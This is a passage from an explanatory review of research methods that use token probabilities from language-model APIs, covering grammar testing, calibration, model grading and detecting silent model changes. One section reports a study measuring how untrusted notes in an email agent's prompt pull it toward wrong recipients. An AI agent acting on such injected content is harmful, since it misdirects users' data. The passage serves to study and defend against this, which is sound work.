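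Short answers are an exception. A tester can ask for one letter and read the logprobs of A, B, C and D from the list for the first output token. Katz uses a related method on open models, measuring the surprisal of every number on a rating scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9. A top-20 list could often supply those numbers too. An incomplete list is also enough to compare some minimal pairs. If the two sentences differ only in the last word and only one of those words is on the list, that word must be the more probable. But in "Every child has studied", the word "studied" follows the verb, so the comparison also needs its probability in both versions.

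Estimating the probability of a whole sentence by sampling is impractical. Suppose an ordinary sentence has 20 tokens with an average logprob of −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent per token. The sentence's total logprob is −40, which gives it a probability of *e*<sup>−40</sup>, or about 4 in 10<sup>18</sup>. A researcher would have to sample about 2.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> times to expect to see it once. At a million requests a second, this would take more than 7,000 years.

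If the API can continue a supplied text, sampling one position at a time takes far fewer samples than sampling whole texts. Estimating a probability of 14 percent to within a tenth of its value takes about 640 samples, so a 20-token sentence made up entirely of such tokens would need about 12,800, whereas echo scoring gave the total logprob in one request. Real sentences also contain less likely tokens, and a single token with a logprob of −8 would need about 300,000 samples for the same precision. The errors also add up across positions. With an error of a tenth at each of 20 positions, the total logprob would typically be off by about 0.45, which could be enough to reverse the result for a minimal pair whose sentences have similar scores.

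### Asking the model for its judgement

A researcher who can see only a model's text output can ask it which of two sentences is better. Hu and Levy tested whether this gives the same result as measuring the probabilities. Their direct method gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. Their prompted method puts the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. The two methods would give the same probabilities if the model could report its own predictions perfectly, but there is no guarantee that it can.

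Hu and Levy compared the methods on six models: three sizes of Google's open Flan-T5, and OpenAI's text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence and choose the more plausible of two words, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the". They also had to judge the grammar of sentences, first one at a time and then in pairs. Hu and Levy wrote three kinds of prompt for each task.

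Direct measurement generally did as well as prompting or better, and the two methods agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. They cite Dentella and colleagues, who asked GPT-3 to judge sentences and concluded from its answers that it did not understand even common words. Those answers might not have shown everything the model had learned. A passed test is less open to this objection, because the model must both make the judgement and report it correctly.

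Even in their prompted tests, Hu and Levy used logprobs to compare responses such as "1" and "2" rather than counting written answers. A researcher with a text-only API would lose these probabilities as well. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4, which many other studies were using, because OpenAI's chat API did not yet return any token probabilities. They also report that OpenAI removed the ability to score arbitrary tokens with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct two days before the EMNLP conference accepted their paper.

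Other researchers have since acted on this result. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) cites it as the reason for measuring token probabilities instead of asking the model for evaluations. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does not use prompting as a main comparison, partly because small models without instruction training may be unable to answer the question.

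Newer and larger models weaken the case against prompting. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) compared the methods on 17 open-weight models with 600 million to 35 billion parameters. Pasternak tested the models on which word in a sentence to emphasise. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

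Comparing string probabilities identified the better sentence more often than chance in all 17 models, and in the smaller ones it clearly beat asking the model to choose between the two sentences. But in three of the larger Gemma 4 models, asking worked much better. Pasternak attributes this to models rarely emphasising words without being asked, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison noisy. Whether the model would have written the sentences matters less when they are already in the prompt.

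To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and italics with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which a model is even less likely to write. Probabilities still beat chance in every model, but their accuracy fell proportionally more than that of the forced choice. The forced choice did significantly better in more than twice as many cases as before. This supports the explanation and suggests that prompting works better for text in an unusual style, if the model is capable enough.

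Scoring a sentence directly and asking the model about it may not measure the same thing. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares direct scores with answers to questions such as which sentence the model is more likely to produce. Pasternak discusses evidence that models may draw on different knowledge when they judge a sentence and when they write one, and loosely compares this to the difference between understanding and speaking. On this view, a researcher would want both methods because neither can replace the other.

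A higher probability may show that a sentence is common, not that it is grammatical, as *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) notes. Probabilities also can't show whom an ambiguous pronoun refers to. When a sentence about John and Bill continues with "he", the model gives "he" the same probability whichever man it refers to. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) therefore had to ask the models whom the pronoun meant.

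Prompted answers can also depend on the order of the options. A model that always picks the first sentence, regardless of grammar, scores 50 percent if the correct sentence comes first in half the pairs, and may score much higher or lower otherwise. To address this, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) presents every pair in both orders and reports how often the model picks the same sentence both times. A customer of a text-only API can do the same, at twice the cost of testing one order.

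For the best closed models, prompting may now work well enough for many questions about grammar, and perhaps better than using probabilities for some. Outsiders can't verify this because they have no probabilities to compare with the answers. Michaelov and colleagues warn that prompting favours large models with extensive instruction training, so it could make closed models look better than most open ones.

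### The yes-or-no proxy for GPT-4o

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) shows that researchers can still use output logprobs to study whether AI agents choose actions based on information they should not trust. In one example, a user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice. The prompt contains her address from a trusted directory, an outdated address, and an untrusted note that names other recipients. Even if the agent chooses the right address, it may have been close to choosing a wrong one.

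The text of the agent's action would not reveal this, so the researchers scored a fixed target, such as "recipient = alice@company.com", under different versions of the prompt. If *q<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of the target's token number *t*, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens, the score is

$$v = \sum_t \left[\log q_t - \log(1 - q_t)\right]$$

A target of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would score 2.20 + 1.39 = 3.58. Each of the 450 tasks contained eight pieces of information. For each task, the researchers scored the target with 256 prompts, one for every possible combination of the pieces, to find out which pieces influenced its score together. They used open-weight models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families.

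GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini do not return logprobs for text that the user supplies, so Liao and colleagues described the proposed action to these models and asked whether the information in the prompt supported it. They read the logprobs of "yes" and "no" from the list for the first output token and subtracted one from the other. Then they removed the untrusted competing information and measured how much the difference changed. The other closed models they tried either rejected requests for logprobs or returned none they could use.

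They compared targets on which untrusted information had a large influence in the open models with targets on which it had little. If the proxy measured the same thing, the first group should have changed more:

| Model | Average change, high-influence targets | Average change, low-influence targets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.690 | 2.976 |
| GPT-4o | 1.410 | 1.454 |

The proxy separated the groups on GPT-4o mini but not on GPT-4o, where the small difference was in the wrong direction. The reason is unclear. GPT-4o may not respond to the same information as the open models that the researchers used to form the groups, or the yes-or-no question may be too crude to detect the effect. Direct scores for GPT-4o would help decide between these explanations.

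The proxy also failed when "yes" or "no" was missing from the list. This never happened with the two wordings of the question used for the table, but it sometimes happened with a third, and the researchers had to exclude five results for GPT-4o mini.

Using open models, Liao and colleagues calculated the influence of untrusted information for 60 targets, once from direct scores and once from yes-or-no answers. The correlation between the two was 0.73 for a Qwen model and 0.76 for a Mistral model. Asking the model to choose between options A and B instead gave correlations between 0.85 and 0.93. This format also needs only the first output token, so it might have been a better proxy to use with GPT-4o. But like Hu and Levy's prompts, it would still measure the model's judgement of an action, not the probability that the model would take it.

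### What researchers want back, and how far open models can replace it

Researchers and developers have asked for text scoring to return. The first poster in *Is logprobs being deprecated* asked whether OpenAI would extend it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, keep improving the davinci models that supported it, or abandon text scoring.

Michaelov and colleagues argue for access on broader scientific grounds. They say they know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, that has returned either probabilities for tokens the user chooses or the full distribution. This may slightly overstate the gap, because OpenAI's later base models reportedly kept prompt scoring. Either kind of access would let researchers compare the probabilities of answers they had written in advance, including ones the model would almost never generate.

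Researchers would need more from providers than probabilities. A commercial service may combine a model with hidden instructions, filters and web search, so a researcher can't tell which part produced a result. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers could offer the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or let customers control the other parts. They also want exact version numbers and lasting access to old versions. On one test of identifying prime numbers, the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 percent between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since retired the GPT-3 models that Hu and Levy tested, so nobody can repeat those measurements.

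Providers can reply that researchers should use open-weight models, and Michaelov and colleagues largely accept this. These models give the full probability distribution over tokens for any text, and a saved copy never changes. The harness can run all its log-likelihood tasks on them through software such as vLLM. Researchers without powerful computers can pay a host such as Hugging Face, which returns logprobs. They can also apply to use the National Deep Inference Fabric in the US or its European counterpart, publicly supported services that give free access to the internal states of widely used open models. In 2023, Hu and Levy had already urged researchers to develop and use open models.

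This reply is convincing for surprisal, perplexity and most work with minimal pairs. A psycholinguist predicting reading times needs a good language model, but it does not have to be GPT-6. Michaelov and colleagues go further and argue that a closed model's higher reported performance is generally not a good reason to choose it, since outsiders can't verify the comparison. They do accept closed models for showing that a task is possible and for studying how products affect their users.

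Open models are a poor replacement when the question is about a particular closed model. A detector can use an open model to score text that may have come from Claude, but this relies on the assumption that the two models assign similar probabilities to the same sentences. An author who wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 on her book can't find out by scoring the book with Llama, because the result would only be evidence about Llama's training data.

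## Research methods that read the probabilities of generated answers

Some research needs only the logprobs of tokens that the model generates, so it could continue on OpenAI's chat models after prompt scoring ended. Researchers use these logprobs to measure how confident a model is in its answers and to check whether a provider has quietly changed a model. Neither method works in its original form on Claude or Gemini 3, which return no logprobs, so researchers have developed substitutes that need less access.

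### Calibration and expected ratings

A model's confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct, and likewise for every other level. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

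Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with 90 percent confidence and 40 with 60 percent confidence. It gets 48 of the first group right (80 percent) and 26 of the second (65 percent), so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and underconfident by 5 in the second. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

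A low calibration error does not guarantee that the confidence is informative. This model is right 74 percent of the time, so it could reach a calibration error of zero by assigning 74 percent confidence to every answer. Its confidence would then not help anyone pick out the wrong answers.

Logprobs are especially useful when one model grades another's writing, for example by rating summaries from 1 to 5. The grader's ratings tend to cluster on a few values, so many summaries tie, and the resulting ranking agrees less well with human ratings. G-Eval, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks the ties with the probabilities of the rating tokens. If *p*(*r*) is the probability of the rating *r*, the score is

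$$\text{score} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r\,p(r)$$

Suppose the grader gives the ratings 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.10, 0.65 and 0.25 for one summary and 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05 for another. At a temperature of zero, it would write "4" for both. The expected scores are 4.15 and 3.65, so the first summary ranks higher.

A top-20 list is long enough for this kind of scoring. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares scores from the full distribution with scores from the top 20 logprobs for three open models that gave yes-or-no verdicts on maths problems. Using only the top 20 changed how well the scores separated right from wrong by less than 0.0001, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the worst case, both verdict tokens were missing from the list for 7 of 4,883 answers.

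In the same test, between 68 and 96 percent of the probabilities for "yes" were within 0.02 of zero or one, depending on the model and the problems. Such probabilities can still rank answers, because 0.999 is higher than 0.990, but they are well calibrated only if the model is almost never wrong when it assigns them.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The alternative is verbalised confidence, or asking the model to write down how sure it is, which works with any API. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), for example, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several open models to choose an answer, justify it in at most 30 words and give a whole number from 1 to 100 as the probability that it was correct.

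Most earlier evidence favoured logprobs, according to Hsiao. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that expected scores like G-Eval's beat written ratings whether the grader judged texts one at a time, in pairs or in lists. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models were overconfident when they stated their confidence, and Dai and Wang (2026) found that the stated numbers clustered on a few round values. The small model that Alves and Vermeersch tested had the same problem. But some earlier studies found stated confidence useful for factual questions.

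Hsiao suspected that this advice was out of date and tested up to 18 models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and open-weight ones, on three collections of texts. SummEval has 100 documents, each with 17 machine-written summaries that experts rated. From HelpSteer2, Hsiao used 800 answers by language models, each with three to five human ratings. Hsiao also took 300 examples from each of nine tasks in AggreFact, which tests whether a source supports a claim.

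The basic prompt asked for a verdict of "True" or "False" and a confidence from 0 to 100, and explained what the numbers meant. Hsiao's improved prompt added a warning that the model had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations". It also told the model to argue for "True", then for "False", before deciding. On AggreFact, the calibration error fell for all ten models tested, including these eight:

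| Model | Error with the basic prompt | Error with the improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The warning produced most of the gain. By itself, it reduced the error by an average of 4.5 percentage points in the older models and 3.6 in the newer ones, while the debate alone made almost no difference. A model that lowers its stated confidence after a warning can become better calibrated without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

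The newer models were not better calibrated than the older ones. With the improved prompt, the five newer models had an average calibration error of 7.9 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for the five older ones. Hsiao calls the older group "pre-2025", although it includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2025. The improved prompt lowered the older models' balanced accuracy, which gives true and false cases equal weight, by 1.8 points, but raised the newer models' by 0.7 points.

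These figures compare two prompts for stated confidence and don't cover logprobs. Hsiao could compare stated confidence with G-Eval only on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On SummEval, Hsiao checked how closely each method's ranking of the summaries matched the experts' ratings. The experts largely agreed on whether a summary was faithful to its source, agreed less on whether it was coherent, and agreed least on whether it had picked out the important content.

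Hsiao then measured how much each method depended on this agreement. G-Eval depended on it less than stated confidence did on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but more on the two GPT-5 models. The match between stated confidence and the experts' ratings improved with each GPT generation, while G-Eval's match with those ratings rose and fell. Hsiao concludes that stated confidence now works better than logprobs for grading with current GPT models.

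That conclusion relies on four models from one company and three qualities of summaries. The measure of sensitivity is also flawed, because a method that ranked summaries equally badly on all three qualities would look perfectly robust. Some of the improved prompt's advantage may come from extra reasoning, since it made the model argue both sides before answering, while G-Eval required only a rating. That reasoning can't explain everything, because the basic prompt for stated confidence did not include it and also did better with each generation.

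Hsiao's results still suggest that researchers who have lost logprobs can use a carefully written prompt as a workable substitute in grading. The prompt can also be used on Claude and Gemini 3.

### About 450 calls for one probability

A researcher who does not trust a model's statements about itself can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If an answer has probability *p*, the standard error of the estimate after *n* independent calls is

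$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the running example, "clear" has a probability of about 0.24. To estimate it with a standard error of 0.02, the researcher needs about 450 calls (0.24 × 0.76 / 0.02²) instead of one. Halving the error to 0.01 takes four times as many calls. At 450 calls per question, Hsiao's 2,700 AggreFact examples would need 1.2 million calls for each model.

Expected ratings take fewer calls to estimate, because a rating of 3, 4 or 5 contains more information than a yes or no and the researcher can tolerate a larger error. For either of the two summaries above, 33 calls reduce the standard error of the average rating to 0.1, which is usually enough to distinguish a score of 4.15 from one of 3.65.

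Sampling may be worth its cost for reasoning models because each call produces a new chain of reasoning. Counting matching answers therefore measures how often the model reaches the same answer across different chains, which the logprob of a single final answer does not.

### Measuring calibration with one biased request per question

Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so a researcher can measure it without knowing each probability precisely. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to measure calibration without logprobs. The method makes only one request per question, but the API must accept logit bias.

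The researcher presents a statement and asks the model to answer "A" for true or "B" for false. A large bias on both letters ensures that the model writes one of them. The researcher also sets the temperature to zero and subtracts log(*t*/(1 − *t*)) from the logit of "A", so that the model answers "A" only if the probability of "true" is at least *t*.

Suppose the logits of "A" and "B" are 2 and 1, so the hidden probability of "true" is 0.731. For a threshold of 0.8, the researcher subtracts 1.386 from the first logit, leaving 0.614. The model then writes "B", which shows that the probability is below 0.8. For a threshold of 0.7, the researcher subtracts 0.847, and the model writes "A", which shows that the probability is above 0.7.

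Carlini and colleagues found a logit by repeating such requests for the same prompt and narrowing the range each time. Plaud and colleagues instead ask about each statement once and use different thresholds for different groups of statements. Suppose one group of 1,000 statements has a threshold of 0.8, and the model's probability is above it for 500 statements, of which 420 are true. In a second group of 1,000 with a threshold of 0.9, the probability is above it for 300 statements, of which 270 are true.

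If the groups are similar, about 200 statements in every 1,000 have probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9, and about 150 of those are true. The model's average confidence in this range is probably near the midpoint, 85 percent, but only about 75 percent of the statements are true, so the model is overconfident by about 10 points. Because the range contains a fifth of all the statements, it adds 0.2 × 10, or about 2 points, to the model's calibration error. The researcher can estimate this without learning the probability of any single statement.

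Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two collections of questions. They could check the results against the real probabilities. In six of the eight combinations of model and collection, their method had the smallest error of any method that used one request per question. Carlini and colleagues' method, which searches for each logit, needed four or five requests per question to do as well.

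Both exceptions involved a Qwen model whose probabilities were mostly close to zero or one, so a single sampled answer was already a good estimate of them. Sampling did better on one collection, and stated confidence did slightly better on the other. If newer models also produce probabilities close to zero or one, these simpler methods may be good enough for them too.

The method needs more questions than one that uses logprobs. If the errors follow the limits that Plaud and colleagues derived, cutting the squared error tenfold multiplies the number of questions needed by about 32 with full probabilities and by about 316 with one-bit answers. Their simulations came close to these rates for a well-calibrated model.

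Plaud and colleagues also used the answers to correct a model, by choosing the temperature at which its probabilities best matched the truth. This achieved over 98 percent of the improvement possible with full probabilities. A customer can set that temperature in ordinary requests if the API permits it.

Logprobs used in this way can depend heavily on which letter stands for which answer. When the researchers swapped the letters, so that "B" meant true, the probability of the same answer changed by an average of 23 percentage points in a Mistral model, 20 in a Llama model and only 4 in the Gemma model. They assigned the letters at random for each question so that a preference for one letter would average out.

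They did not test a commercial API, where answers near a threshold could vary between identical requests. OpenAI still documented logit bias in August 2026, and its permitted range covered the biases they needed. But the method also requires a temperature of zero, which customers can't set while a GPT-6 model is reasoning. The method is therefore most likely to work with OpenAI's non-reasoning models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and perhaps models that accept a reasoning effort of "none", through the Chat Completions API.

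Most of those models also return logprobs, so researchers have little need for the method with them. It would be most useful for Claude and Gemini 3, but Claude does not accept logit bias and Gemini 3 appears not to. For these models, researchers still have to use stated confidence or repeated sampling.

### Noticing that a model has changed

Customers usually expect a model with a fixed version name to stay the same. Developers have tested software against it, researchers want others to be able to repeat their experiments, and regulators may have assessed it only once. But providers can change its weights, its hidden instructions or the software that runs it. Three times in 2025, users of xAI's Grok on the social network X received a version with altered hidden instructions. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

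*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* surveyed how many services on OpenRouter return logprobs and introduced a cheap test for detecting changes to a model. Chauvin and colleagues send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the top logprobs. Almost any change to a model alters most of its weights, so even a prompt unrelated to the change is likely to produce slightly different logprobs afterwards.

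The logprobs also vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because the calculations depend on which computer receives the request and which other requests it handles at the same time. The researchers therefore collect ten responses from before a possible change and ten from after it, and compare each token's average logprob in the two groups. If a token is missing from one of the lists, they give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its real value can't be higher.

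The test statistic is the average difference between the two groups. If *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the average logprobs of token *i* before and after, and *m* tokens appear in the lists, then

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |a_i - b_i|$$

Suppose the averages for "blue", "clear" and "grey" are −0.44, −1.44 and −2.44 before and −0.50, −1.38 and −2.29 after. The differences are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.15, so *S* is 0.09. To check whether that is more than normal variation, the researchers mix the 20 responses, divide them at random into two groups of ten and calculate *S* again. They repeat this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions give a value of 0.09 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

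Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models with up to eight billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each model by fine-tuning it, adding random noise to its weights or removing some of them. They compared the method with two tests that use only text. One measures accuracy on 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares 50-token answers to 25 prompts.

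| Test | Ability to separate changed from unchanged models | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The middle column shows the probability that the test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. The margins of error for the top two overlap, so the overall advantage over the algebra questions could be small. The difference in cost is more striking. At GPT-4.1's price, sending the request every hour would cost 14 cents a year. At that rate, collecting the ten responses needed for each side of a comparison takes ten hours.

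Logprob tracking was also much better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra test required the removal of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required the removal of half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. All three tests were less effective at detecting LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

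Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They counted only large shifts that stood out clearly from an endpoint's usual variation, but they could not confirm which changes were real. Two of the 37 appeared in paid and free versions of the same endpoint, and another was probably a change in how the service displayed tokens. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

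Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the suspected changes, partly because the researchers monitored more of them. Their rate of change was also about four times as high, with 34 changes in a combined 31.5 years of observation, compared with three in 11.3 years for the endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Azure. None of those three was on OpenAI's own service. A customer who uses an open-weight model through a host therefore can't assume that the service will stay the same.

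The one-token test does not show what has changed or whether the answers have become worse. Comparing a model's output signature gives more clues about the cause but requires many more logprobs. The test can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as an adjustment that makes answers shorter. A provider could evade it by recognising the test request and returning stored logprobs, though Chauvin and colleagues think being caught doing this would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

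### Finding changes from text alone

Logprob tracking could not have helped Claude's customers in 2025, when faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem went undetected for weeks, although it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak. The paper, which shares four authors with the one on logprob tracking, presents B3IT, a test that needs only text.

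B3IT depends on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token, which the researchers call border inputs. At a temperature near zero, a model nearly always gives the same answer to an ordinary prompt, but its answer to a border input varies between the two tokens. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, after which the model gives only one of the two answers.

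With two possible tokens whose logits differ by *d*, the probability of the higher one at temperature *T* is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose an update turns an exact tie between two tokens into a logit difference of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favored token's probability rises from 0.5 to only 0.5025, and the customer would need about 40,000 samples to make the standard error as small as this 0.0025 increase. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.99995, and a few samples are enough to notice that the other token no longer appears.

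The researchers found many exact ties, which in theory should almost never occur. They attribute the ties to rounding and to variation between identical requests. Low-precision number formats such as BF16 make ties more likely because two slightly different logits can round to the same value.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts to a model, three times each, at the lowest temperature the API allows. They keep the prompts that produce different first tokens and sample each of them 50 times as a reference. Each later check samples five of these prompts three times each. A prompt with two equally likely answers will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. The chance that this happens with all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

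The researchers tested B3IT on altered versions of nine open models. It scored 0.90 at separating changed from unchanged models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's price. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing scored 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year. B3IT performed almost as well as logprob tracking and could usually detect a single step of fine-tuning, with a score of 0.87.

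B3IT costs about 15 times as much as logprob tracking because it sends 15 requests an hour instead of one, though it can complete a full check within the hour. Almost any customer can afford either method, so the price matters less than the fact that B3IT doesn't work on every model.

The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints that cost at most 50 cents per million tokens on average. They found at least one on 73 percent of the endpoints after 1,000 prompts, and on 76 percent after 2,000. The share rose to 78 percent when they included models that had to reason before answering. They could try higher temperatures on the rest, but a prompt whose answers vary at a higher temperature is less sensitive to changes.

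Two endpoints failed because their reasoning was hidden, so the researchers could not see the first token the model generated. This seriously limits monitoring of the best commercial models, whose reasoning is usually hidden from customers. B3IT also needs a low temperature, which GPT-6 models don't accept while they reason. Chauvin's summary of both methods, *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, describes B3IT as applicable to basically any API that returns only text. That seems too optimistic for reasoning models such as GPT-6 Astra.

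B3IT also gives less information about the changes it detects. Once a tie has broken, the model gives the same answer whether the change was small or large, while logprobs would show how much each token's probability had changed. To keep monitoring the model, a customer then has to find new border inputs, because the old ones may no longer produce ties. Many endpoints also behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at one just above it. This difference is unexplained, but Chauvin and colleagues suspect that providers' software treats zero as a special case.

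In a trial of B3IT on commercial services, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and reported eight lasting changes. A public record confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two others, both to a DeepSeek model, may have been similar replacements. The trial shows that B3IT can detect real changes, but one confirmed case isn't enough to tell how many of the other alarms were correct or how many changes the test missed.

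### A proposal to restore logprobs for some models

Chauvin proposes that providers return logprobs for generated tokens, especially from open-weight models and models that are no longer among the most advanced, because "model stealing isn't a threat" for them. Chauvin also wants providers to always disclose changes to their models and infrastructure, so that customers can check whether a change affects them.

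The proposal is easiest to accept for open-weight models, whose weights are already public. Companies may still have something to protect in their older private models. In 2024, when OpenAI already offered GPT-4, it asked Carlini and colleagues to keep the hidden dimensions of its GPT-3.5 models secret.

A provider could reduce that risk by returning only a few logprobs for the first output token. Logprob tracking, which detects changes in a model, needs no more than that and worked with the five that Azure returned. Five logprobs for one token are of little use for recovering the last layer or distilling a model, as long as logit bias does not affect them, and the published test for number formats uses 20. Five would often also be enough to read a model's confidence in a one-word answer.

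Disclosure alone would not replace monitoring. Together AI publicly announced its replacement of the Mistral model, but a customer who missed the announcement would have kept sending requests to a different model under the old name. A provider also can't announce a fault it hasn't noticed yet, as happened with Claude in 2025.
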